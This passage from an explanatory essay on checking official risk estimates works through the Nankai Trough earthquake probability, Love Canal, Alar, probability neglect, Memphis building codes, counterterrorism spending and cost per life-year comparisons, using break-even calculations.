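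The committee strongly recommends that local governments tell residents Nankai is in "Rank III", the highest of three danger classes. If they need a number, it would like them to stress the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt. Rank III begins at 26%, so the bottom of the low range falls outside it. This advice still favors the high figure, but a mayor can now see the low one too, and why the committee prefers the high one. JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) reports confusion in the areas that have to prepare. Nippon.com's *Damage Projections for Nankai Trough and Greater Tokyo Earthquakes* prints both ranges.

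News reports often put the 80% probability beside the government's latest worst case of 298,000 deaths, as Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) does. Multiplying the two gives 238,000 expected deaths, which is far too many because the probability covers every earthquake from about magnitude 8 upward, while the death toll is for one of magnitude 9. The committee thinks earthquakes of that size are at least ten times rarer than the ordinary great ones. The toll also assumes a winter night on which few people evacuate early. If many did, tsunami deaths would fall from over 200,000 to about 90,000.

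### Areas that seemed safe

Municipalities in Kumamoto and Hokkaido had tried to attract businesses by saying that their earthquake risk was lower than on the Nankai coast. They suspended these campaigns after earthquakes struck Kumamoto in 2016 and Hokkaido in 2018. Survivors of recent earthquakes often told Ozawa that they were unprepared because they had expected the next big earthquake to strike the Nankai Trough.

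It is hard to say how much of this the missing figure caused. If the Nankai figure had been 20%, a town in Kumamoto could probably still have called itself safer, and the claim might have been true despite the earthquakes that followed. The towns' mistake was to present a lower risk as safety.

The same thing can happen without any inflated number. Yoshihiro Hiramatsu, a seismologist at Kanazawa University, writes in the Seismological Society of Japan volume that publicity about a fault under the city of Kanazawa may have made the nearby Noto peninsula seem safe. The committee had assessed no faults in the north of the peninsula, so the calculated chance of strong shaking there looked low. A magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck Noto in 2007, before Hiramatsu had worked out how to warn people, and a magnitude 7.6 earthquake followed in 2024.

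The Nankai figure's effect on spending is unknown. Ozawa reports that the Headquarters receives about ¥8 billion a year, but that money pays for probabilities and maps covering the whole country. A remark about securing a budget is evidence of what one member wanted. To show that money was misdirected, someone would have to compare spending by region before and after 2013, then make a case for what spending would have been if the summary had included the 20%.

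The two-hazard model from earlier gives a rough idea of how much harm the error might have done. If the standard method was right in 2013, the published figure of 65% or so was just over three times too high, and splitting a fixed budget by it would have raised the remaining losses by 18%. If the two methods deserved equal weight, the best estimate was about 43%, so the published figure was 1.5 times too high and would have raised the remaining losses by about 2%. Since the scientists on the subcommittee preferred the standard method, the estimate best supported by the evidence probably lies between these cases. The model leaves out the damage to public trust, which may have been greater.

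The high figure also didn't lead to the preparation its supporters hoped for. After 2013 the government aimed to cut the worst-case death toll by 80% in ten years, but the 2025 estimate was only 8% lower. Fukuwa blames households and companies, which did too little while public works went ahead. They might have done even less if they had been told 20%, but nobody has tested that.

### What to look for in other decisions

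The Nankai case suggests three warning signs to look for when checking other official figures: a method used for only one hazard, a lower figure left out of the summary, and talk of budgets in a scientific discussion.

A special method can be legitimate. The Nankai Trough has one of the best earthquake histories of any plate boundary, and the committee had a sensible reason to think that a model using the size of each earthquake would perform better than one that ignored size. The reviewer should run the standard method on the same hazard and see how much the answer changes. If it changes a lot, as it did here, the assessors need to show that their method has worked elsewhere. The reviewer should also ask whether they would have adopted the method if it had given the lower figure.

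Finding a missing figure mostly means reading the appendices patiently. In 2013, anyone who read as far as page 43 could have seen the whole dispute in one table. Readers of short official pages were less likely to learn of it. In April 2024, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Probability of the Next Megathrust Earthquake Along the Nankai Trough* gave English readers only the 70 to 80% figure.

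Remarks about budgets are the hardest to find. The education ministry first told Ozawa that some of the minutes he wanted did not exist. He learned that they did from another set of minutes, in which a member asked whether officials had deleted "a very sensitive discussion" and an official promised to release it on request. The ministry eventually released it but blacked out passages, saying that publication would bring a flood of phone calls. A reviewer who finds a remark about budgets learns why officials preferred a figure, but still has to check the figure itself. Hashimoto's objections to the harbor data, for example, don't depend on whether anyone at the meeting mentioned money.

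## Identifying the pressures that keep a high figure in place

Few committees leave minutes as revealing as those on the Nankai Trough, so a reviewer usually has to infer from other evidence why a high figure has stayed in place. The pressure may come from frightened residents or from people whose jobs depend on the hazard, and each kind leaves different evidence. Most of these pressures can also keep a figure too low.

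### Repetition and silence

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this can spread alarm through a society. A striking event gets people talking about a danger. The talk makes the danger easier to call to mind, so others find it more plausible and talk about it too. This "availability cascade" continues partly because people who know little treat their neighbors' alarm as evidence, and partly because doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming callous or stupid.

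A cascade can start from very little evidence. Suppose the residents near a waste site each have one private clue about whether it is dangerous, and each clue is right 60% of the time. Danger and safety seem equally likely at first, and the residents speak in turn. If the first two say the site is dangerous, the third should agree even if their own clue suggests otherwise, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same. A hundred residents may then agree because of two clues, which together justify only a 69% probability of danger. Whether the site is safe or dangerous, there is about a 31% chance that the neighborhood will settle on the wrong answer.

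A reviewer can check for a cascade by tracing each published claim to its source and counting the independent measurements. Twenty reports that merely cite the same study add no new evidence. Silent doubt among specialists is harder to detect, but an anonymous poll may reveal it.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped about 21,800 tons of waste in Love Canal, an abandoned trench in Niagara Falls, New York. A school and houses later went up beside it. Heavy rain in 1976 and 1977 brought some of the chemicals to the surface, and newspapers began reporting residents' fears. One resident, Lois Gibbs, organized her neighbors to demand help. In 1978 the state declared a health emergency and agreed to move 239 families, and in 1980 President Carter ordered another 700 moved. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste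 sites. EPA had started drafting such a law before the publicity, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage.

Some of the alarm came from a weak study, which reported in 1980 that 11 of 36 residents had chromosome damage. It tested volunteers and had no control group. Someone leaked it before EPA's reviewers had finished reviewing it, and the New York Times put it on the front page. A better study, which compared residents with people from another neighborhood, found no excess damage.

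Kuran and Sunstein go further and write that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Their source is a review of "unfounded health scares" by an advocacy group, the American Council on Science and Health. Later studies by New York's health department had mixed results. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) detected no difference in overall death rates between former residents and the rest of the state. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) counted 304 cancers among 5,052 people, 5% fewer than state rates would predict. Bladder cancer was 44% more common than expected and kidney cancer 48% more common, though chance could explain either. The study left out cancers diagnosed before 1979 and ended in 1996, when many residents were still fairly young. *Reproductive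 outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) found significantly more premature births among women living near the canal before the relocation.

The fears of 1980 therefore went well beyond the evidence, but the claim of "no abnormal health trends" was also wrong. Critics of health scares can also repeat one another. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) again used Love Canal as an example of neglecting low probabilities, and cited the 1999 article rather than the state's new mortality study.

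### Alar

Growers sprayed Alar on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their color. It breaks down partly into UDMH, a chemical that causes tumors in animals. *Perils of paradigm*, an article on chemical regulation, reports that the television program *60 Minutes* devoted a segment to the danger on February 26, 1989. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had estimated that about 1 in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. Kuran and Sunstein quote the NRDC's plan for the story to "achieve a life of its own". Schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

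Kuran and Sunstein treat Alar's withdrawal as a result of the scare, but EPA had begun a special review in 1984 because of tumors in several kinds of animals (EPA, *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide*, 1993). More than three weeks before the broadcast, EPA had also announced that it would seek a ban. It estimated five deaths per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime (Los Angeles Times, *The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency has proposed*, 1989). EPA did not think this risk justified emergency action, and according to another Los Angeles Times report (1989), it planned to allow Alar until July 1990. After the broadcast, the manufacturer, Uniroyal, stopped selling Alar for food crops in June 1989. The scare probably brought the withdrawal forward by a year or more, at a high cost to growers.

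How far NRDC overstated the risk depends on which estimate is used for comparison. Its figure was about five times EPA's February estimate, though EPA's covered lifetime exposure rather than exposure in early childhood. It was 26 times the 1 in 111,000 that EPA gave in response to the scare, and 60 times the agency's later estimate of 1 in 250,000. Critics like to quote the last ratio, but it relies partly on evidence that nobody had in February 1989. EPA, for its part, had underestimated how widely Alar was used. It first believed that growers used Alar on 4 to 5% of apples, then raised this to 15%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*.

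Scientists still disagree about the hazard itself. Kuran and Sunstein cite a United Nations panel that considered Alar harmless to people, but in 1993 EPA still classified both Alar and UDMH as probable human carcinogens. The European Union puts UDMH in its second-highest category for carcinogens (Álvarez, Arena and colleagues, 2025, *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance daminozide*).

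The Alar dates suggest a simple check. If an official estimate was already high before the publicity began, the publicity cannot explain it.

### Reactions that look like evidence

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares news media, agencies and activist groups to amplifiers that can strengthen or weaken a signal about danger. People's reactions then have effects, such as lost sales and new rules, that can be much larger than the direct harm.

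People can also mistake a response to a hazard for proof of danger. In August 1978, New York's health commissioner advised pregnant women and children under two to leave Love Canal temporarily. He meant to protect the most vulnerable, but the precaution frightened residents it didn't cover. Lois Gibbs, a resident, demanded to know what the site would do to everyone else. An assessment makes the same mistake when it cites evacuations, bans or past spending as evidence of a large risk.

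The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a common example of amplification. A presidential commission expected it to cause less than one case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the public reaction for stopping the construction of new American nuclear plants for 30 years, and argue that pollution from the coal and oil plants built instead did far more harm. They overstate the accident's role, because utilities had already started canceling reactors as costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed.

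Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992) tested the theory on 128 hazard events in the United States, combining counts of news stories with ratings by experts and students. Press coverage was roughly proportional to the physical damage, which would be unexpected if the media mostly exaggerated. Perceived risk depended more on how many people a hazard had exposed than on how many it had killed or injured. The theory as a whole is hard to refute because it allows for both amplification and weakening without predicting which will occur.

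### When the probability stops mattering

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. A vivid description can be enough to cause this neglect, which lasts longest when nobody mentions the cost of precautions. Sunstein cites a study in which frequent flyers, who bear more of that cost, were less willing to pay or wait for extra airline safety.

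Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe several experiments, including an earlier one by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee that supplied the first two rows of this table.

| Question | Lower probability | Higher probability | Answer at lower | Answer at higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to avoid a $20 loss (median) | 1% | 99% | $1 | $18 |
| Payment to avoid a painful shock (median) | 1% | 99% | $7 | $10 |
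| Payment to remove a cancer risk, plain description (mean) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $59 | $241 |
| Payment to remove a cancer risk, vivid description (mean) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $212 | $250 |
| Payment demanded to accept a shock today (median) | 1% | 100% | $50 | $50 |

Zeckhauser and Sunstein divided 67 Harvard law students into four groups and asked what they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water. Two groups read only that arsenic could cause cancer. The other two read that the cancer was gruesome and "eats away at the internal organs". Students given the plain description would pay about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. Those given the vivid description would pay almost the same to remove either risk. Their average answers imply that preventing one cancer is worth $212 million at the smaller risk and $25 million at the larger.

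The students had to choose from a list whose lowest amount above zero was $25, so someone willing to pay $100 to remove the larger risk could not give the proportional answer of $10 for the smaller one. That could explain why even the answers to the plain description rose only fourfold, but not why the vivid description made the difference almost disappear.

In the shock experiment, 70 students named the lowest payment they would accept, knowing that the shock would go ahead if the experimenters' price was higher. This gave them a reason to answer honestly. Some considered a shock a year away. The researchers expected the delay to add anxiety and raise the price, but it made no significant difference. The groups had only 12 to 23 members and a few students asked for enormous sums, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of probability, though it should have detected a hundredfold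 one.

Outrage may work the same way as fear. In a 1998 experiment by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein also report, people faced the same risk from either nuclear waste or radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. They felt much more threatened by the waste, and the difference was almost as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater.

Probability neglect can keep a high estimate in place, though it does not raise the estimate itself, because few people will check a number that makes no difference to them. A reviewer can ask those requesting the money how much they would want if the probability were ten times lower. If they would want the same amount, correcting the figure will not change the request.

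### Unequal blame

Officials may face an inquiry for missing a disaster but usually not for overspending on prevention. Kuran and Sunstein describe officials seeking "reputational insurance" by expressing concern about a spill they think harmless, in case the public later decides otherwise. They also report signs that officials doubted terrorists had caused the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800 but took the idea seriously in public. The security measures that followed cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Zeckhauser and Sunstein add that George W. Bush's administration suspended a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water and restored it after an outcry. These examples make the pressure plausible but don't show how strong it is.

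Blaming officials more for underestimates than for overestimates could push their estimates up. Suppose that blame grows in proportion to the size of an error, measured in powers of ten, and is nine times heavier for underestimates. The figure that minimizes an official's expected blame then has a 10% chance of being too low. If a typical error is a factor of three, that figure is about four times the median and 2.2 times the expected value.

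About 90% of such estimates would later prove too high. So would about 70% of honest expected values, because a few very large risks pull the average up. A reviewer would need around 30 past estimates to tell the two apart.

Fear of blame can also push an estimate down. A false alarm about food can ruin farmers, and an official who works closely with them may fear that outcome more than a few cancers that nobody will trace. In the Alar case, EPA twice declined to suspend the product immediately, so its officials were not simply trying to avoid blame for missing a danger.

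### Budgets, careers and sales

When a budget or a product depends on a high estimate, lowering the estimate costs somebody money. The hurricane-modeling firms sold their forecasts to insurers, and a member of the Nankai committee spoke openly about securing funds. People in this position need not be dishonest. Someone who believes a danger is serious is more likely to take a job fighting it, so the belief may have come before the financial interest.

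Other people profit when a hazard looks small. Hooker's parent company, Occidental Petroleum, paid almost $250 million in its main settlements over Love Canal, and would have gained from any evidence that the waste was harmless. Uniroyal wanted to keep selling Alar. AI companies have an interest in both high and low estimates, since a product that seems dangerously powerful may attract investors while one that seems safe is easier to sell.

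Funding statements and client lists show who has an interest in the estimate. The best check is to compare estimates of the same risk from people with opposing interests. If a manufacturer's estimate and an environmental group's differ by a factor of two, their interests have not mattered much. If the estimates differ by a factor of 100, the reviewer should find out which assumptions account for the gap.

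### Do people simply care more about some victims?

The explanations above assume that people demand too much protection because they misjudge the danger. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues in *Priorities for Preventive Action* that this is usually wrong. He surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 deadly risks. Each person saw 60 pairs of risks and answered questions such as which had killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to its victims, and which the government should spend more to reduce. Friedman scored each risk by how often people chose it.

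People knew roughly which risks were bigger. They picked the deadlier of two risks 72% of the time, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. But this knowledge had little to do with how much they wanted the government to spend. After controlling for the other answers, a risk that scored ten points higher for harm scored only about one point higher for spending. Ten more points for unfairness went with about four more points for spending, and ten more for government responsibility went with more than three. Terrorism ranked 51st for harm, second for unfairness and third for spending.

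That is a serious objection to treating counterterrorism budgets as proof that the public exaggerates the danger, because people may know that terrorists kill few Americans and still want more protection from murder than from accidents. But the question about responsibility may partly repeat the one about spending, which would inflate the correlation between them. Friedman replies that people ranked nuclear war first for responsibility but only 21st for spending.

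Because the survey measured only how people ranked risks, someone could correctly place terrorism in the middle of the list and still think it kills 50 times as many people as it does. The results are also correlational, and Friedman acknowledges that people may call a risk unfair to justify spending they already favor. News coverage could influence whether people judge a risk unfair as easily as it influences their sense of how likely it is.

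Friedman's argument best explains spending on dangers that people know to be rare, such as terrorism. It explains much less about Love Canal, where parents believed that chemicals were making their children sick. It does not explain inflated figures from specialists, such as the hurricane forecasts. It also does not explain the arsenic experiment, because dread of a gruesome cancer is a good reason to pay more to avoid it at any probability, but not to pay the same amount for a tenth of the protection.

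When a budget reflects a judgment about victims, a reviewer who finds the estimate accurate can still ask whether that judgment justifies the cost.

### Using motive as evidence

An assessor's motive to report a high risk makes the report weaker evidence that the risk is high, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. For example, a reviewer might start out thinking a risk is equally likely to be high or low. If a disinterested assessor would report a high risk 90% of the time when it was high and 10% of the time when it was low, such a report should raise the reviewer's probability that the risk is high from 50% to 90%. If an assessor who gains from a high figure would report a high risk 90% of the time when it was high and 60% of the time when it was low, the same report should raise that probability only to 60%. If an assessor would report a high risk regardless of the evidence, the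 probability should stay at 50%.

An assessor's motive is most useful for deciding what to check. If the assessor benefits from a high figure, the reviewer should start with the choices that raised it most and ask what the figure would have been under the alternatives. If the assessor benefits from a low figure, the reviewer should look for groups of people or routes of exposure that were left out.

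Judging a study by its sponsor alone can be badly misleading. Scott (2008) reports in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration* that in 2008 Gibbs called New York's follow-up of Love Canal residents a "final whitewash". The health department had reasons to want reassuring results, but three years later its researchers reported the excess of premature births. The US Department of Homeland Security, which spends heavily on counterterrorism, partly funded Friedman's survey. This funding is a reason to examine how the survey measured unfairness and responsibility, and Friedman has published the data.

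Evidence that goes against its sponsor's interest deserves extra weight. Uniroyal had an interest in finding UDMH harmless, but early results from its own two-year study showed tumors in mice. EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) cites those results as part of the case for the ban.

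## Comparing the remedy with its cost and with other uses of the money

A reviewer may only need to know whether a risk is above or below the level at which a safety measure pays for itself, rather than exactly how large the risk is. That break-even level is often easier to work out than the risk.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a flood has probability *p* in any year and would cause a loss *L*. A barrier that costs *C* a year would prevent a share *E* of that loss. On average the barrier prevents *p* × *L* × *E* a year, so it is worth its cost if that amount is at least *C*. The break-even probability is therefore

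*C* / (*L* × *E*).

If a flood barrier costs $10 million a year and would prevent half of a $5 billion loss, it breaks even when the probability of the flood is 10 ÷ (5,000 × 0.5), or 0.4% a year, which is one flood in 250 years. If the official estimate is 1% a year, the barrier is worth building as long as that estimate is less than 2.5 times too high, and a reviewer who is confident of that can stop checking.

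The cost has to be expressed per year too. At 3% interest, a barrier that costs $257 million to build and lasts 50 years costs about $10 million a year. If it also carries a road worth $4 million a year to drivers, the reviewer should subtract that from the yearly cost, which lowers the break-even probability to 0.24%.

Passing this test shows only that building the barrier is better than doing nothing. If the city has a fixed budget and could prevent $3 of fire damage with each dollar, the barrier must also prevent at least $3 of damage per dollar, which raises the probability needed to justify it to 1.2%. At the official 1%, the city should build the barrier if it can raise new money, but should spend existing money on preventing fire damage.

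### Should Memphis build for California's earthquakes?

Large earthquakes struck the New Madrid seismic zone, in the central United States, in 1811 and 1812. Geologists have found signs of earlier ones around the years 900 and 1450, which suggests an average interval of about 500 years. In the early 2000s, local governments were considering a new national building code that would require new buildings in Memphis to meet standards similar to southern California's.

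In 2003 the seismologists Seth Stein and Andrew Newman and the engineer Joseph Tomasello argued against the code. Builders in the Memphis area spent about $2 billion a year, and the three expected the code to add at least 10%, or $200 million a year. FEMA expected earthquakes to cost Memphis only $17 million a year. Its figures also implied that buildings there were five to ten times less likely to suffer damage than buildings in San Francisco or Los Angeles.

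The critics thought even FEMA's figure was probably too high, because it relied on USGS hazard maps that used a magnitude of 8 for the largest earthquakes, while recent studies put the 1811–12 earthquakes in the low 7s. The maps also treated earthquakes as random in time, which gives a 10% chance of a large one within 50 years. If strain has to build up first, the chance is much lower soon after an earthquake, and two models based on this assumption gave 0.4% and 0.01%. Because they had only three dates to work from, the critics said only that the chance was below 10%.

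Their example of waste was the Memphis veterans' hospital. Its restoration, including earthquake strengthening, cost $64 million, and designers removed nine of the tower's 14 floors. Mother Jones (2011) put the cost at nearly $100 million and quoted Stein's prediction that when the building comes down in 100 years, "it'll never have been shaken seriously". He will probably be right, but if large earthquakes strike at random, on average once every 500 years, there is an 18% chance of at least one in those 100 years.

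Two USGS seismologists, Arthur Frankel and Susan Hough, each published a reply in 2003 titled *Comment on "Should Memphis build for California's earthquakes?"* Frankel ran the national mapping project, and Hough had led the study behind the critics' lower magnitudes. According to Michigan Tech's *New Madrid Seismic Zone*, lecture notes that lean toward the critics, Frankel objected that they had ignored the research behind the maps and that their cost comparison was unrealistic. He offered no better comparison. The critics answered that the maps had no scientific consensus behind them and cited Parkfield, California, where seismologists had made a poor forecast under unusually favorable conditions.

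Frankel made a stronger case in 2004. *Comment on "How can seismic hazard around the New Madrid seismic zone..."* quotes his conclusion that the hazard near New Madrid can match or exceed San Francisco's, but only for shaking rarer than once in 500 years. If a large earthquake comes every 500 years, about one in five such earthquakes would produce shaking above the level exceeded once in 2,475 years. The 500-year level has to be lower than the shaking in nearly all of them, so a city that designs for that level is hardly designing for a large New Madrid earthquake.

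Both sides could accept that a building that stands for 50 years faces much less risk in Memphis than in San Francisco, but that the shaking could be as bad if the large earthquake does come. The remaining question was how much a city should spend to protect its buildings from an earthquake that most of them will never experience.

### Three codes at once

Memphis at first let owners choose which building code to follow. By 2008 they could use the national code, a version of it with the hazard lowered to the 500-year level, or a regional code from 1999. In *The balance*, an exchange on a USGS mailing list, Frankel (2008) complained that a ten-story building could now have 45% less earthquake resistance than the older code had required. He wrote that this level was well below the typical shaking expected in a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes.

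In a message reproduced in *The balance* (Wang 2008), Tomasello accepted the calculation as essentially correct but objected that few buildings in the county had more than five stories. He gave figures for shorter buildings. The table shows the force a building must withstand, as a multiple of what the 1999 code required.

| Height | With the 500-year hazard | Under the full national code |
|---|---|---|
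| 2 stories | 0.90 to 0.94 | 1.7 to 2.9 |
| 5 stories | 0.70 to 0.77 | 2.5 to 4.8 |
| 10 stories | 0.56 to 0.61 | 2.0 to 3.8 |

Tomasello also argued that engineers design for floods and winds with return periods of 500 years or less, and should do the same for earthquakes. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a 2,500-year wind is usually only moderately stronger than a 500-year wind, whereas designing for the 500-year earthquake level in Memphis instead of the 2,500-year level would leave out most of the force of a large earthquake.

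### What the extra strength costs

A 2013 study for the US standards agency NIST priced six buildings, including an apartment block, a hospital and a school, under different building codes. Meeting the national code cost at most about 1% more than meeting the older local code, and up to about 3% more than designing for wind alone. The stronger designs reduced expected repair costs, and the risks of collapse and death, by roughly half. Doubling the earthquake force a building must withstand can add little to its price, because the structure is only part of the cost and most of it would be needed anyway.

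The 2003 comparison of $200 million with $17 million was biased against the code. The $200 million would strengthen one year's new buildings for as long as they stood, while the $17 million was a single year's loss for every building in the city. A better comparison uses a single building worth $1 million, for which FEMA's figures imply an average loss of $388 a year. If the code halves that loss, it saves $194 a year, or $9,700 over 50 years, which is about 1% of the building's cost. Discounted at 3% a year, the saving is worth about $5,000 today, or 0.5% of the building's cost.

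Before counting any lives saved, the code costs 10 to 20 times what it saves in damage if the premium is 10%, and one to two times if it is 1%. The critics accepted that the code might eventually save a few lives a year. Saving three lives a year, valued at $10 million each, would be worth $30 million, which is more than the $20 million a year that a 1% premium would cost builders but far less than the $200 million that a 10% premium would. Because the two cost estimates differ tenfold, construction costs mattered at least as much as the seismology in this dispute.

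The NIST study deserves more weight than the 10% figure, which was offered as an initial estimate. NIST helps run the national earthquake program, so it had an interest in the result, but it based its prices on actual designs. It did not price single-family houses, whose builders complained most. Charlier (2012) reported in *New code rules rattle Memphis, Shelby home builders* that stricter rules could add thousands of dollars to a new home. The county commission's estimate was 15 to 50%, according to a news report that Mark Handler (2013) reposted on a building-code forum, and Tomasello later said 10 to 15%. Nobody seems to have checked these figures by pricing actual designs, as NIST did for larger buildings.

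The Memphis area eventually adopted the national code, at least for large buildings. In March 2009, the State of Tennessee's *Memphis/Shelby County Exempt Jurisdiction Audit* found that Memphis was still enforcing the older code's earthquake provisions. Atkinson's *Quake Control* (2014) reports that Shelby County, which includes Memphis, adopted the 2012 national code in October 2012 without changes or waivers. The argument over houses continued, and in August 2015 an ordinance to ease their earthquake rules passed the second of three readings, according to a television report in Mark Handler's *Proposed earthquake building codes get researchers, commissioners shaking* (2015). Pulley, a permitting company, now lists the 2021 national code for Memphis, with local amendments.

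The critics also asked what else the money could buy. They put the cost of a police officer or firefighter at $60,000, so $200 million would pay for about 3,300 of them. But private developers would bear most of the code's cost, and they would not spend the savings on police officers or firefighters. The comparison is fairer for the veterans' hospital, because taxpayers paid for it and the government could have spent the money on treating patients.

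### Counterterrorism

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States raised its spending on domestic security by about $75 billion a year. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied a break-even test to that increase. They assumed that the new measures reduced losses from terrorism by 45%, which they considered generous. If each attack would cause $100 million of damage, about what they expected from a successful car bomb in Times Square, the spending would break even at $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year, which is more than four a day.

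Larger attacks need not be so frequent. At a loss of $5 billion each, the same formula gives 33 attacks a year. At $200 billion, roughly the cost of September 11, it gives 0.83, or one every 14 months.

The total combines measures that differ greatly in cost per life saved. In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller assumed that without new measures hijackers would kill about 300 people a year, the equivalent of another September 11 every decade. Stronger cockpit doors cost $40 million a year and prevented about a sixth of those deaths, or $800,000 per life saved. Air marshals cost $900 million a year and prevented about a sixtieth, or $180 million per life saved. If the true risk were ten times lower, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved and might still be worth having. Even if the risk were ten times higher, the marshals would cost $18 million per life saved, which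 would still be poor value.

The main objection to these calculations is that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, adapt to protective measures. Someone who cannot hijack an aircraft may bomb a train instead. Suppose a measure stops half of all attacks on airports, but 60% of the attackers it stops go on to do equal harm elsewhere. The measure then prevents only 20% of the loss, and its break-even probability is 2.5 times as high as it seemed.

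Adaptation can also strengthen the case for spending, because visible security may deter attacks. The formula depends on how many attacks there would have been without that security, which nobody can observe. A reviewer who uses the low rate of attacks since 2001 instead is assuming that security deterred no one.

This is a serious problem when judging a single measure, but it probably doesn't justify the whole $75 billion. Deterrence would have to prevent an attack close to the scale of September 11 every year. In the 1990s, when the country spent far less on domestic security, its worst attacks were years apart and much smaller. The case for spending is stronger, though still not strong enough, after two other adjustments. Much of the equipment and training also works against natural disasters, and Friedman's survey suggests that people may knowingly want more protection from murder than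 from accidents. Even if losses from terrorism counted at ten times their usual value, the spending would have to prevent 167 Times Square bombs a year to be justified.

### The price of a year of life

A reviewer can compare measures that mainly save lives by dividing each measure's cost by the years of life it saves, which avoids having to decide what a life is worth. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) did this for 587 American measures. Some saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved.

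| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

For 185 of the measures, Tengs and Graham also had national figures on cost and use. In a summary for the think tank NCPA, Tengs estimated that these measures together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The same money spent on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years. In a 1996 paper, Tengs and Graham expressed the difference as about 60,000 lives lost each year to poor allocation.

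Overstating a hazard makes controlling it look more cost-effective in these tables than it is. If an agency estimates a chemical's cancer risk at ten times the true figure, controlling the chemical seems to save ten times as many lives as it does, at a tenth of the true cost per life. Assessors of toxic substances often used upper-bound risk estimates, so the real gap in cost per life saved between toxin control and medical care could be even wider than the table suggests.

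Redoing the division can also reveal errors in published cost figures. NCPA's summary gives school-bus seat belts as an example of waste, at $1.6 million a year to save one child's life annually and $2.8 million per year of life. These figures are inconsistent. A child who survives might live another 65 years, so the cost would be about $25,000 per year of life, below the median for all measures. The $2.8 million figure is right only if the belts save about half a year of life annually.

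### Superfund and lead paint

The Superfund cleanup program, which Congress created after Love Canal, is a common example of expensive protection. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi studied 150 of its sites in *How Costly Is "Clean"?* (1999). They estimated that cleanup at most of the sites would prevent less than a tenth of one cancer case, at a cost of more than $100 million per case prevented. If preventing a case is worth $10 million, the benefit of such a cleanup is less than a tenth of its cost.

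Old lead paint harms children's brains, and removing or sealing it looks like a much better use of the money. Elise Gould estimated in *Childhood Lead Poisoning* (2009) that each dollar spent on controlling it returns between $17 and $221, largely because the children earn more as adults. Even the lowest figure is at least 170 times the return on a typical Superfund cleanup, if the cleanup's only benefit is preventing cancer.

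Heather Klemick and colleagues (2020) found that cleaning up Superfund sites contaminated with lead reduced the share of nearby children with high blood lead by 13 to 26%. Counting only cancer cases leaves out this benefit. Because some cleanups remove lead, a reviewer should compare particular sites with particular housing programs instead of ranking Superfund as a whole.

### Heinzerling's objections

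Polluters pay for many Superfund cleanups, so the money saved by dropping one might never go toward reducing lead paint hazards. Heinzerling also pointed out that much of the money Tengs and Graham proposed to move was not being spent, because governments had never put most of the toxin controls in their data into effect. The $2.8 million median therefore mostly describes proposals that officials rejected, and is weak evidence that they spend carelessly.

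She also objected to discounting future years of life. Tengs and colleagues used a rate of 5% a year, so a year of life saved 30 years from now counts as less than a quarter of one saved today. That makes preventing cancer, which can take decades to develop, look more than four times as expensive. Tengs acknowledged that counting only deaths leaves out illness and damage to wildlife.

These objections mainly weaken the figure of 60,000 lives, which a reviewer shouldn't quote as deaths caused by regulation. They have less effect on the differences in cost between measures. If discounting raised the median cost of toxin control fourfold, removing it lowers that median from $2.8 million to about $650,000 per year of life. Assuming that toxin control's other benefits are worth as much as the years of life it saves halves the cost again, to about $325,000. That is still almost seven times the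 median for injury prevention.

A measure can also cost a lot per year of life saved but little in total. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved but only $2.8 million a year in total, about 0.01% of the $21.4 billion.

The comparisons are most reliable when the same people would pay for both measures and the benefits are of the same kind. Heart transplants cost $158,000 per year of life saved, while testing Black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236. Both are medical care, so Heinzerling's objections hardly apply, and a health service could save about 670 times as much life per dollar with the testing and treatment. But hospitals already tested 80% of these babies. Reaching the rest would cost only $45,000 a year and save 192 years of life, so any further money would have to go to other measures.

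## Ruling out a disaster that was averted or is still to come

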